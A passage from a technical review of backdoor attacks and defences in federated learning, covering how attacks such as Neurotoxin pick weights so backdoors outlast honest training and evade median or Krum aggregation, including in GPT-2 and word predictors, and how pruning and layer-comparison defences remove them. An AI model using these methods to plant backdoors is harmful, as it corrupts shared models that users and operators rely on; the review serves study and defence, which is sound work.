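Excluding 1% to 5% of the weights always made Neurotoxin's backdoor last longer than an ordinary one. Excluding 15% did so with only one set of triggers, and excluding 35% or more always made the backdoor shorter-lived. At its best settings, Neurotoxin can therefore change 95% to 99% of the weights, so it is better described as avoiding the few weights that honest clients change most than as hiding in a small unused region.

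Excluding the 45% of weights that honest clients changed most worked poorly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training under such a tight restriction. The type of model may also contribute. In a word predictor, many of the least-changed weights probably belong to words that nobody typed in the last round, and those weights are of little use for a trigger made of common words. A longer attack might still have trained the backdoor into the remaining weights, so the result does not establish that they lack the capacity to hold it.

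Accuracy on the main task gives some indirect evidence of whether that task needs the weights Neurotoxin uses. If it doesn't need them, Neurotoxin should lower accuracy less than an ordinary attack does. On Reddit, both attacks lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point or less in the 40-round tests. In the CIFAR-10 test with common inputs, accuracy fell from 67.5% before the attack to 65.2% after an ordinary attack and 62.3% after Neurotoxin, whose backdoor lasted longer. Accuracy recovered in later rounds.

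Neurotoxin's backdoors may also last longer because they better tolerate changes to their weights. Zhang and colleagues estimated the curvature of the attacker's loss, meaning the error on poisoned examples, after injection. (Zhou and colleagues' penalty used the curvature of the main-task loss.) On CIFAR-10, the curvature in the steepest direction was 899 for the ordinary backdoor and 210 for Neurotoxin's, so a shift of a given size in that direction would raise the ordinary backdoor's loss about four times as much. It is unclear from these measurements how much of the extra lifespan came from this tolerance and how much from avoiding honest updates.

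Random noise added by the server shortens the life of a backdoor hidden in quiet weights. In the Reddit experiment, a small amount of noise cut the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor from 17 rounds to 13, and that of Neurotoxin from 70 to 41, which was still about three times as long as the ordinary backdoor's. The noise makes little difference to the ordinary backdoor because honest updates already disturb it, but it is a large change for weights that would otherwise hardly move.

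### Choosing weights that respond to the trigger

*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack based on the same observation. They submitted the paper in April 2022, and Neurotoxin appeared while it was under review. Shi and Ji's attacker selects a much smaller set of weights than Neurotoxin's and checks that the trigger can use them. The paper calls these weights "redundant neurons", although each is a single entry in a weight matrix.

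The attacker behaves honestly at first and stores the shared model from each round. It then gives every weight i two scores. The redundancy score is the largest change over the last τ rounds:

εᵢ = max |change in weight i in one round|

A low score means that the weight has been quiet. Taking the largest change and not the average rules out a weight that made even one big move. The sensitivity score compares how strongly the weight affects the loss on triggered and normal inputs:

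χᵢ = average |slope on triggered inputs| − average |slope on normal inputs|

For triggered inputs, the loss measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's chosen answer. A weight with a high score can therefore help the backdoor considerably and has relatively little effect on normal inputs.

Here are three invented weights:

| Weight | Changes over three rounds | Redundancy score | Triggered slope | Normal slope | Sensitivity score |
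|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.01, 0.30, 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The attacker chooses A. It rejects B because of the jump in the middle round, which Neurotoxin would not have detected because it uses only the last round. It also rejects C, which honest clients change least, because C has almost no influence on the attacker's goal. Shi and colleagues found that many rarely changed weights were similarly unusable because their connections to the rest of the network were too weak.

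A single setting, θ, controls how many weights the attacker selects. With θ = 30, a weight must be among the 30% with the lowest redundancy scores in its layer and among the 30% with the highest sensitivity scores. If the two scores were unrelated, 9% of the weights would pass both tests. In the retina experiment 15% did, so weights with low redundancy scores passed the sensitivity test more often than they would by chance.

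The attacker next trains an honest model on its own data, freezes all the weights it has not selected, and trains the rest on a mixture of normal and triggered inputs. Two further techniques are meant to make the backdoor last:

- While training, the attacker feeds the model random noise and penalises any slope this produces in the selected weights. If noise does not pull on them, other clients' data may not either.
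- After training, it traces the most active path from the attacker's class back towards the input, and increases the weights along that path until main-task accuracy begins to fall.

On retina images, 20 rounds after an attack, the success rate was 22% higher with the noise penalty alone and 31% higher with the strengthened path alone. Each lowered accuracy on the main task by less than one point. These techniques do not depend on how the attacker chose the weights, so part of the attack's durability comes from something other than that choice.

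### Four uses and four software platforms

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks that resemble real uses of federated learning, with ten clients taking part in each round.

| Use | Model | Clients | Client data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting retina disease | Inception v3 | 10 | evenly distributed |
| Recognising faces | VGG-Face-16 | 10 | all pictures of a person on one client |
| Predicting whether borrowers repay | three fully connected layers | 51 | uneven |
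| Detecting malicious comments | TextCNN | 100 | evenly distributed |

With θ = 30, the attacker changed less than a fifth of the weights, and the backdoor still worked more than 88% of the time on all four tasks after ten more rounds of training. On retina images, main-task accuracy fell by about 2.6 points in the attack round, a drop the server's operator could mistake for ordinary variation.

Face recognition was much harder to attack discreetly. The attacker's client had no pictures of the people on other clients, so a model trained on its data recognized them poorly. Accuracy fell by 21.4 points in the attack round when the attacker used only selected weights, compared with 46.2 points when it used every weight. Any operator watching accuracy would notice even the smaller drop.

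Selecting too few weights also failed. With θ = 10, the attacker used about 4% of the retina model's weights, and the backdoor's success rate was only 84% immediately after the attack. On faces, the success rate with the same setting was 43% after ten more rounds.

These results seem to contradict Neurotoxin's, where leaving out even 15% of the weights usually hurt the attack, but the two attacks were tested under different conditions. Shi and colleagues chose weights that respond to the trigger, could enlarge their update because no server clipped it, and measured success after ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues had to fit the backdoor into small updates and tracked it until it disappeared. About 15% of the weights can evidently hold a backdoor for a while, but a larger share may be needed for it to last.

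A test of durability gave a similar result. After a single attack in round 20 of the retina task, a backdoor in selected weights outlasted one in randomly chosen weights, but one that used the whole model lasted longest. Shi and colleagues explain that the whole-model backdoor had changed the model so drastically that honest updates could not easily undo the change. It also did the most damage to the main task. Selecting weights is clearly useful to an attacker who can change only part of the model.

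The triggers were 100 ordinary test inputs from one class, which the attacker wanted the model to assign to another. As in Zhou and colleagues' tests, the success rates may only show that the model memorised these inputs.

Shi and colleagues tested whether four open-source federated learning platforms, TensorFlow Federated, PySyft, FATE and PaddleFL, would let a client submit such an update. In FATE and PaddleFL, the client runs its own training, so the attacker could replace the training code. In TensorFlow Federated and PySyft, the server directs the client's training step by step, so the attacker copied the model, trained it outside the platform and substituted the result before the upload. On the loan data, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on every platform.

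The attack took less than 30 seconds, well within the roughly two minutes that the servers wait for a client by default. A faster version, which considered only the fully connected layers and trained for one pass, was slightly less effective. These times are for a three-layer network, and a large image model would take longer. The tests show that the software does not stop a client from replacing its model, but they did not target a deployed service. Shi and colleagues doubt that this or any other existing attack would work in a federation of millions of clients.

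### Pruning, noise and the median

As expected, Fine-Pruning was somewhat effective against a backdoor in little-used weights. Shi and colleagues tested its pruning step on their attack, using one client's clean data, and the attack's success dropped sharply once they had pruned more than 40% of the units. The backdoor that used the whole model survived pruning better, so avoiding the main task's weights made the backdoor more vulnerable to this defence.

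The obstacle was that accuracy on the main task also fell noticeably as pruning continued. In Liu and colleagues' original experiments, accuracy had stayed high even after the defender removed most of a layer. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the defender's limited data, because one client's images may not activate units that matter to the other clients. They left out the fine-tuning step because fine-tuning on one client's data reduced accuracy further.

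Their explanation is plausible for uneven data but less convincing here, because they ran most of the defence tests on evenly distributed retina images. A tenth of an evenly distributed collection should show fairly accurately which units are active. Whatever the cause, they tested a defender with only one client's data, and the defence might work better when many clients report their activations, as in Wu and colleagues' voting scheme.

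Differential privacy, which here means clipping every update and adding random noise to the total, had a similar trade-off. With noise levels below 0.01, the attack's success fell by only 1 to 4%. A noise level of 0.1 made the backdoor ineffective but lowered main-task accuracy by nearly 45 points.

Taking the median of each weight's updates worked better against the basic attack, which succeeded about a third of the time. The attack targets weights that honest clients hardly change, so even a modest malicious change is an outlier. Suppose nine honest clients change a weight by between −0.002 and 0.003, and the attacker changes it by 0.5. The average is about 0.05, but the median stays within the honest range. After Shi and colleagues adapted the attack, however, its success rate against the median rose to 85%. Krum stopped a single enlarged update, but a repeated attack without enlargement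 succeeded 94% of the time.

### Choosing layers before weights

Choe, Park and colleagues (2024), in *SDBA*, questioned whether one exclusion rule suits a whole model. They attacked one type of layer at a time, then varied the share of weights excluded in the most promising layers. In an LSTM, a combination of two layers worked best. The layer that handles the incoming word held the backdoor longest when the attacker excluded 80% of its weights, while the layer that carries context from one word to the next worked best with no exclusions.

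In GPT-2, the best target was the first layer of each feed-forward block, which other research has linked to recognising patterns in text. Excluding the weights there that honest clients often changed made the backdoor fade sooner, so the attacker did best by using the whole layer. Excluding a small share of weights, as Neurotoxin does, therefore does not always help, and in GPT-2 the choice of layer mattered more than how often honest clients changed individual weights.

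Without defences, the backdoor in GPT-2 had a lifespan of 565 rounds at a threshold of 50%, compared with 391 for Neurotoxin and 355 for an ordinary attack. In the LSTM, the figures were 166, 118 and 36, but the threshold was only 3%, so a backdoor that worked 4% of the time still counted as surviving. Choe and colleagues define lifespan from the start of the attack, but count from its end in their discussion. Counting from the end fits the LSTM results better, because the attack lasted 100 rounds and an ordinary backdoor is unlikely to have disappeared for good after only 36 of them.

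*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attack more than Neurotoxin does. The malicious client changes only the least-updated 5% to 25% of the weights, which in Neurotoxin's terms means excluding 75% to 95%. Four clients train a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video, and the attacker wants it to miss incidents filmed in low light.

With occasional attacks and plain averaging, the backdoor's success peaked at 56.7% on average and settled below 50% within the first 20 rounds after the attack. It exceeded 25% in an average of 336 later rounds, but by another measure it settled below 25% after 120 rounds on average. These figures cannot both be literal counts for the same curve, so the measures probably smooth or average the results differently. Even without a backdoor, a detector will miss some dark videos, so part of the remaining 20% to 30% may be ordinary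 error. The experiment is weak evidence that the weights honest clients change least can hold a lasting backdoor on their own.

### Changing the trigger instead of the weights

Several papers from 2025 made backdoors last longer by changing what the model has to learn. *SPA* (2025) trains the model to represent triggered inputs much like ordinary members of the target class, so the backdoor conflicts less with what the model learns from honest clients. After an attack window of 100 rounds with three malicious clients and no defence, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds.

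Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, adjust the trigger during the attack. They look for a pattern that makes the model's output on a triggered image as different as possible from its output on the same image without the trigger. Their attackers left after round 400 of training on CIFAR-10, and the attack's success rate stayed high for more than 1,000 rounds, while Neurotoxin's declined gradually. Neurotoxin also lasted longer when combined with the adjusted trigger, so the choices of trigger and weights can complement each other.

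A trigger fitted to a model may work partly because it exploits weaknesses the model already had. Testing the same pattern on a model that nobody had attacked would show how much of its success depends on the backdoor. The comparison with Neurotoxin also has a problem, because Wang and colleagues describe Neurotoxin as updating only the "top-5%" of the weights in each round, whereas the original excludes those weights and trains the rest. If their code follows their description, they tested a different attack. They report that Neurotoxin worked only 10% of the time under norm clipping, although Zhang and colleagues had clipped updates in all their experiments.

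*DOPA* (2025) reports the longest-lasting backdoor among these papers, injected by one malicious client over 50 rounds. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% throughout 2,000 rounds under several defences. It remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under another defence, which discards extreme values for each weight.

### How honest clients train

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how much honest clients change the model in each round. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, compared the training settings in 15 papers on federated backdoors. They found that researchers had often chosen the honest clients' settings without much justification, and that some of these choices favoured the attacker.

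In Neurotoxin's CIFAR-10 experiments, the honest clients' learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell from about 0.2 in round 500 to 0.0001 in round 2,000. The attacker's rate was 0.02. In the test with common inputs, the attack began in round 1,800 and lasted 250 rounds. If the published schedule applied, honest clients had already reached their minimum rate when the attack ended, and that rate was 1/200 of the attacker's.

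Honest training would have erased any backdoor slowly under those conditions. The ordinary attack had the same advantage, so comparing 116 rounds with 279 is still meaningful. But the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how long a backdoor would last in a federation that continues to learn at a normal pace.

Lachnit and Karame tested four newer attacks on image classifiers but did not rerun Neurotoxin. They recommend a fairly high learning rate, small batches and ten passes over the local data per round. Against A3FL, an attack that adjusts its trigger to anticipate changes in the shared model, these settings shortened the backdoor's lifespan by 98.6% with no other defence in place, even though the attacker adapted its settings in response. Main-task accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

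Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, including those the client's data don't affect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.001, a weight that nothing else changes loses 0.01% of its value per step, or about 63% over 10,000 steps. Momentum, a common addition to training, would speed up this loss. When Lachnit and Karame raised the decay setting from 0.0001 to 0.001, the longest lifespan of A3FL's backdoor fell by 95.6%, while main-task accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 points.

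## Pruning when backdoor neurons are not dormant, 2021 to 2026

Fine-Pruning and client voting both prune the least active units first, and both struggled when a backdoor shared units with the main task. Even when a backdoor uses units with low activation, defenders can't tell them from idle units by their activation. From 2021, researchers began to look instead for units that can change the model's output unusually easily.

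### Perturbing units to expose the backdoor

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, searched for units that could produce the attacker's error without the trigger. They changed each unit's incoming weights and bias by a limited percentage, so that its output became

f((1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b)

Here w is the unit's incoming weights, h the outputs of the previous layer, b the bias and f the activation function. The perturbations δ and ξ can range from −ε to ε. With ε = 0.4, the setting in most of the experiments, weights and biases can change by up to 40%. The defender chooses the perturbations that most increase the loss on clean images.

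Backdoored networks made more errors under these perturbations than an honest network. Most of these errors assigned images to the attacker's target class, although none of the images contained the trigger. Poisoning had left the target class with more training images than the others (7,250 compared with 4,750 each), which might have explained the result. To check this, Wu and Wang trained an honest network on similarly unbalanced data, and it was no more sensitive than the first.

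The toy unit described earlier shows why this works. Its threshold of 0.8 is a bias of −0.8, so an ordinary image with a score of 0.6 does not activate it. Increasing the incoming weights by 40% raises the score to 0.84, and shrinking the bias by 40% lowers the threshold to 0.48. The unit now outputs 0.36. Multiplied by the outgoing weight of 20, this adds 7.2 points to the attacker's class, which is more than the correct class's lead of 2.5 points. A unit with an output of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 would add only 0.2 points if it became 40% more active.

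The defence turns this test into a pruning method:

1. Give every unit a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights. All the masks start at 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and perturb all the units at once in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Adjust the masks to lower a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under perturbation.
4. Repeat with new batches and new perturbations, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
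5. Prune every unit whose mask has fallen below 0.2, and leave the others as they were.

If m stands for the masks and L for the loss on clean images, the third step minimises

α L(m w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) w, (1 + ξ) b)

where the maximum is over all allowed perturbations. With α = 0.2, the perturbed loss counts four times as much as the ordinary one. Lowering the toy unit's mask to 0 costs nothing on clean images and makes the unit harmless. The largest possible multiplier for its weights is then 0.4, which gives a score of 0.24, below even the reduced threshold of 0.48.

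The perturbation is essential. When Wu and Wang set α to 1, so that only the ordinary loss counted, none of the masks came close to zero. Pruning units in order of their mask values still removed the backdoor once about 5% of the units were pruned, but it also began to harm performance on the main task.

The paper's explanation of the method still assumes that backdoor units are dormant on clean images and that the perturbation activates them, but the method doesn't require this. A unit that is already active on clean images should also be sensitive to the perturbation if raising its output further favours the attacker's class. The experiments don't establish how many of the pruned units were of each kind.

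### How much clean data it needs

A defender learns only one mask per unit. ResNet-18, the network in the main experiments, has 4,810 units but 11 million weights, so a small set of clean images may be enough to learn the masks. Wu and Wang tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which worked at least 92% of the time before the defence. The table gives the range across the six attacks, with each result averaged over five runs.

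| Clean images | Attack success after pruning | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3% to 3.7% | 0 to 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.3% to 4.0% | 0.2 to 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.2% to 5.7% | 4.1 to 8.4 |

With 500 images, the new method reduced attack success to below 1% for five of the six attacks. Fine-Pruning did much worse on some of them with the same images. When the trigger was a random pattern blended faintly into the whole picture, it left attack success at 65.4%, compared with 0.5% for the new method. With 50 images, the new method still removed most of each backdoor, but the loss of accuracy would be hard to accept in many uses.

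The defender also has to choose the settings well. Against the blended trigger at ε = 0.4, using ten steps instead of one to search for harmful perturbations raised the remaining attack success from 0.5% to 31.3%, because too many units then looked suspicious. At ε = 0.1, the same change lowered it from 65.2% to 0.9%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure these differences. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the defence on a known attack first, and report that similar settings worked for three different attacks.

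Removing these backdoors required pruning far fewer units than in the early experiments, where the defender deleted most of the last convolutional layer. The blended trigger required pruning 233 units, about 5% of the network. In a small digit recogniser, pruning two units in the second convolutional layer reduced attack success from almost 100% to 0.4%, with accuracy at 99.0%. Pruning 150 of the 512 units in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.4% and accuracy at 92.5%. Fine-Pruning examines only the last convolutional layer, which may be the wrong place to look in a deeper network.

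### Measuring sensitivity from the weights alone

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, removed the need for clean data. They reasoned that a small trigger can change the answer only if some channels react strongly to small changes in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. Calculating it exactly is difficult, but for channel k in layer l it cannot exceed

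‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

Here ‖wₖ‖ is the size of the channel's own incoming weights, and σ(W) is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch any input. All the channels in a layer share the factors for earlier layers, so the defender needs to compare only their own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues arrange those weights as a matrix and calculate its stretching factor, vₖ. They prune the channel if

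vₖ > μ + u d

where μ and d are the mean and standard deviation of the factors in that layer. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, the defender prunes every channel above 1.6. The weight limits in the client-voting defence use a similar rule, but they apply it to single weights.

Zheng and colleagues checked this reasoning by measuring how much adding the trigger to an image changed each channel's output. In a backdoored ResNet-18, most of the channels with extreme changes also had unusually high sensitivity bounds.

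Pruning these channels cut the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. The same attacks had an average success rate of 18.2% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 39.3% after Fine-Pruning, both of which used 500 clean images.

The gap between the two newer methods is less certain than those averages suggest. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left one attack, in which the trigger shifts every class to the next, working 86.2% of the time. Attack success averaged 6.9% over the other six. For three attacks, the results table also lists the same accuracy and attack success, to two decimal places, for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and a different defence, so some of those figures may be copying errors.

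The method needs only the combined weights, so a federated server could presumably use it even under secure aggregation. However, Zheng and colleagues tested it only on centrally trained image classifiers. The server would also have to choose u. Values between 3 and 4 worked for most networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not suit the others. Without clean data, a defender who prunes too much cannot detect the damage.

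An attacker could also try to keep the sensitive weights within the normal range, as Hong and colleagues did in their handcrafted backdoors. A unit like the toy one might also escape pruning because its unusually large weight is an outgoing one, and its incoming weights could look ordinary.

### Do the measures select the same units?

A unit can have both low activation and high sensitivity. The toy unit, for example, is inactive on clean images but reacts strongly to a perturbation. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) cites earlier work that found a strong positive correlation between the size of a unit's weights and its contribution to the backdoor. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) reports that backdoor units tend to connect strongly to backdoor units in the previous layer, while clean units connect only weakly to them. On this evidence, backdoor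 units can form a recognisable subnetwork with large weights, whether or not clean inputs activate it.

A researcher who knows the trigger can compare the criteria directly. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* defines two quantities for each unit, the changes in loss on clean inputs and on triggered inputs when the unit is pruned. Pruning the toy unit greatly changes the loss on triggered inputs but not on clean ones, while pruning a unit that the backdoor shares with the main task greatly changes both.

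There appears to be no published count of how many units low activation, curvature, lack of recent change and sensitivity select in common in a backdoored network. The nearest direct comparison concerns ordinary pruning. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) measured the overlap between two sets of selected units, A and B, as

(number of units in both A and B) / (size of the smaller set)

In tests on toy problems without backdoors, one pruning method ranked units by relevance, which it calculates by tracing a prediction back through the network, and another ranked them by the size of their weights. The units they deleted overlapped very little, even though the pruned networks behaved similarly on the training data. Similar accuracy after pruning is therefore poor evidence that two methods found the same spare capacity.

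### Removing the influence of known attackers

A federated server has information that the buyer of a finished model lacks, because without secure aggregation it sees each client's update. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, use those updates to repair a shared model after another system has identified the malicious clients. Lockdown and similar defences restrict clients during training instead. FedUP needs no training data and no long history of updates, only the previous shared model and the clients' models from the latest round. It works like this:

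1. Average the honest clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models.
2. Score every weight by how much the two averages differ and how large the weight is in the shared model.
3. In each convolutional or fully connected layer of the honest average, set the highest-scoring weights to zero.
4. Send the pruned model to the remaining clients for a few rounds of ordinary training.

The score of weight i is

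(malicious averageᵢ − honest averageᵢ)² × |shared weightᵢ|

The algorithm as printed multiplies by the weight itself, which would put every negative weight at the bottom of the list. The text refers to the magnitude of weights, so Romandini and colleagues probably intended the absolute value.

Here are three invented weights:

| Weight | Shared model | Honest average | Malicious average | Score |
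|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.096 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.002 |

The server prunes weight A first. The malicious clients changed weight B just as much, but B is small in the shared model, so its score is a twelfth of A's. FedUP reverses the logic of Fine-Pruning by deleting weights that matter to the model, and it relies on honest clients to relearn any useful function those weights had.

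In the backdoor tests, 5 to 20 clients trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 30% to just under half of them were malicious. The trigger was a small white square.

| | Evenly distributed data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Weights pruned | 10% to 12% | 3% to 5% |
| Attack success before | 81% to 93% | 73% to 93% |
| Attack success after | 2% to 4% | 2% to 5% |
| Largest loss of accuracy | 2 points | 2 points |
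| Recovery rounds | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |

Models retrained from scratch without the malicious clients gave the attacker's answer 1% to 4% of the time, so the repair was almost as good as retraining. Retraining took 23 to 56 rounds.

Romandini and colleagues also tried simpler repairs. Excluding the malicious clients and continuing to train left part of the backdoor in place after ten rounds. Pruning random weights helped only a little. Pruning the largest weights in the malicious models removed the backdoor, but accuracy usually took eight to ten rounds to recover and sometimes never fully recovered. Comparing malicious and honest models therefore seems to matter mainly for preserving accuracy on the main task.

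These results depend on the server knowing who the attackers are. The paper offers a proof that FedUP works whenever honest clients are in the majority, but the proof assumes that a detector can then identify the malicious ones. An attacker the detector missed would contribute to the "honest" average and take part in the recovery rounds. The experiments covered the opposite mistake, excluding an honest client, which lowered test accuracy by no more than two points.

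In the tests, the server made the repair in a round when the malicious clients were attacking. If they had already switched to sending honest updates, the difference between the two averages would presumably reveal much less.

It is also unclear how well a server would choose the share of weights to prune. Romandini and colleagues give a formula based on how similar the clients' updates are. For their evenly distributed data, it yields nearly 14%, although they state the result as about 10%. They report results for the best percentage in each test, which a server could not identify without knowing how well the backdoor still worked. They say that slightly different percentages make little difference but give no figures.

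### A few layers carry the backdoor

FedUP scores weights throughout the network, but the backdoor may depend mostly on a few layers. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a five-layer image classifier on clean data, then trained a copy of it on poisoned data. They swapped layers between the two networks and measured attack success after each swap. Replacing the weights of the backdoored network's first fully connected layer with clean ones disabled the backdoor, while the other swaps into that network made little difference. Copying only that layer's backdoored weights into the clean network was enough to give it the backdoor. They found similarly small sets of critical layers in two larger networks, ResNet18 and VGG19.

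This is evidence against the idea that a backdoor spreads through whatever capacity is left over. The backdoor could still use spare units, because the swaps replaced whole layers, and a critical layer can contain both busy and idle units. One layer of five may also be a large part of the network, since the first fully connected layer in small image classifiers often has more weights than all the others combined.

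The result seems to conflict with Wu and Wang's experiment on a digit recogniser, where pruning two convolutional units worked far better than pruning the fully connected layer, but the two experiments test different things. Zhuang and colleagues' backdoored network began as a copy of the honest one, whose early layers could probably already detect the shapes in the trigger, so only a later layer had to change to connect those shapes with the attacker's class. Pruning can disable a backdoor by removing an early detector that the poisoned training never changed.

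*Poisoning with a Pill* (2026) provides evidence that statistics computed over a whole update can fail to reveal changes confined to a small subnetwork, so a server that compares whole updates can easily overlook a concentrated backdoor.

### Comparing and replacing layers

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, respond by comparing clients one layer at a time. Their server doesn't need clean data or a list of attackers, but it does need every client's individual update and an honest majority. For each layer, it calculates how much the clients disagree about the direction of change:

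d = average over all pairs of clients of (1 − cosine similarity of their updates in that layer)

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 if they point in the same direction, about 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious. In an ordinary layer, every pair of updates is 0.3 apart. In a layer that carries the backdoor, pairs within each group are also 0.3 apart, but the 64 pairs with one honest and one malicious client are 1.2 apart. The average over all 190 pairs is then about 0.6, twice the average in an ordinary layer.

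The server divides each layer's value by the median and selects the five layers with the highest results. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Group the clients by their updates in the selected layers. The largest group becomes the trusted set, and the rest are suspects.
2. Check both groups again, using a fixed set of deeper layers and scores accumulated over several rounds. Move suspicious clients out of the trusted set and rescue suspects that look honest.
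3. For each remaining suspect, replace the selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client. Keep the suspect's other layers.
4. Average all the models, with a weight of 1 for trusted clients, 0.7 for rescued ones and 0.3 for those with replaced layers.

For the second step, the paper describes a high score as a sign of an honest client, but its rule clears suspected clients with low scores, so either the description or the rule must be wrong.

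Replacing layers is meant to keep useful knowledge that the server would lose if it discarded the whole update, especially if it has flagged an honest client by mistake. In the main tests, 20 clients with uneven data took part in every round, and four were malicious. The attacks included Neurotoxin.

| Images | Highest attack success | Average accuracy | Average accuracy with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
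| MNIST | 0.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 66.7% | 69.8% |

The server wrongly flagged between 1% and 9% of honest clients. FLAME, an earlier defence that also kept attack success low in all these tests, wrongly flagged almost a third. When Abacha and colleagues added the parts of their defence one at a time, rescuing suspects improved accuracy by 1.6 points, more than any other part, including replacing layers.

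Attack success stayed below 2.6% when attackers poisoned only the critical layers or imitated the direction of honest updates. On CIFAR-10, the attack on critical layers raised the share of honest clients flagged to 16.4% and reduced accuracy to 84.7%.

An honest majority of clients did not always keep attack success low. On CIFAR-10, it stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. FedUP worked with 9 of 20 clients malicious because Romandini and colleagues told the server which ones they were. FedSurrogate has to identify the malicious clients itself, and its first step treats the largest group as honest. It also cleans updates before they enter the model and does not search for a backdoor already in it.

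### Spiking networks

The clearest recent failure of pruning quiet units involves a spiking network. The attack in *Temporal Poisoning* alters recordings from a camera that reports changes in brightness as separate events. It changes the timing of events but not their total number at each pixel. The attacker alters only recordings that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct.

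The defender measured each unit's average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings, then pruned the units that fired least in the last hidden layer until accuracy fell by about four points. Pruning did not remove the backdoor in any of the six combinations of data and network. Attack success did not change in three of them. In the other three, it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 points over three runs, but the runs differed so much that the drops may be due to chance.

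According to the paper, the network learned the trigger with units it already used for ordinary recordings, because the attacker poisoned the data and did not edit the weights directly. This explanation is inferred from the failure, since the experiment did not measure which units the trigger used. It is also incomplete, because the backdoors in *BadNets* came from poisoned data too, and some of them used units that were inactive on clean images.

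Another possible reason is that an average firing rate discards timing. A unit could fire equally often on clean and triggered recordings but at different moments, and this ranking would miss the difference. The defender also skipped fine-tuning and did not try sensitivity-based pruning, which might have found units that average activity missed.

A simple check of the recordings worked much better. It counted the events in each time step and compared the pattern with that of clean recordings, without examining the network. It detected at least 93% of poisoned recordings for every type of trigger, with false alarms on 1% of clean ones. In federated learning, however, only the clients could run this check, because the recordings stay with them.

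## Restricting or filling spare capacity during training, 2023 to 2026

Pruning a finished model works only if something distinguishes the backdoor's units from the others, and federated training may make them harder to tell apart. In *Lockdown*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) applied Zheng and colleagues' method, which deletes unusually sensitive channels, to two image classifiers with the same kind of backdoor, one trained centrally and the other by federated learning. In the federated model, no channel stood out by its sensitivity or by the size of its weights. Pruning that model reduced attack success to about 30% only after accuracy had dropped by about 35 points.

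Huang and colleagues call this poison coupling. It may not happen in every federation, since Wu and colleagues weakened several federated backdoors by limiting extreme weights. But it is a reason to defend the model during training, before the backdoor and the main task become hard to separate. Lockdown does this by limiting how much of the model each client can train. TrojanDam lets clients train the whole model, while the server keeps the spare weights in use.

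### Giving each client part of the model

In Lockdown, each client has a mask, which is a list of the weights it may train. By default the mask covers a quarter of the model. Training works like this:

1. The server draws one random mask and gives it to every client.
2. In each round, a client receives only the weights in its mask and trains them on its own data.
3. The client drops the smallest of these weights from its mask. Before it next trains, it adds the same number of weights from outside the mask, choosing those where the loss on its own data has the steepest slope.
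4. The server averages the changes, and the next round begins with the new masks.
5. After the last round, the server counts how many masks contain each weight and sets the unpopular weights to zero.

Let mᵢⱼ be 1 if client i's final mask contains weight j, and 0 if it doesn't. The server keeps weight j only if

Σᵢ mᵢⱼ ≥ θ

The main experiments used 40 clients and set θ to 20, so the server kept a weight only if at least half the clients included it in their masks. Suppose a weight helps the model recognise the trigger and does nothing else. The loss on poisoned images has a large gradient with respect to that weight, so four attackers add it to their masks. Even if ten honest clients happen to include it too, only 14 masks contain it and the server deletes it. The server would also delete a weight that only 12 honest clients need for a class the others rarely see, so Lockdown loses more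 accuracy when client data are uneven.

The main test used CIFAR-10, with four attackers who poisoned half their data. Huang and colleagues varied the share of the model that each client could train. The first column below is ordinary federated averaging.

| Share of weights each client trains | 100% | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, even data | 68.4% | 61.1% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
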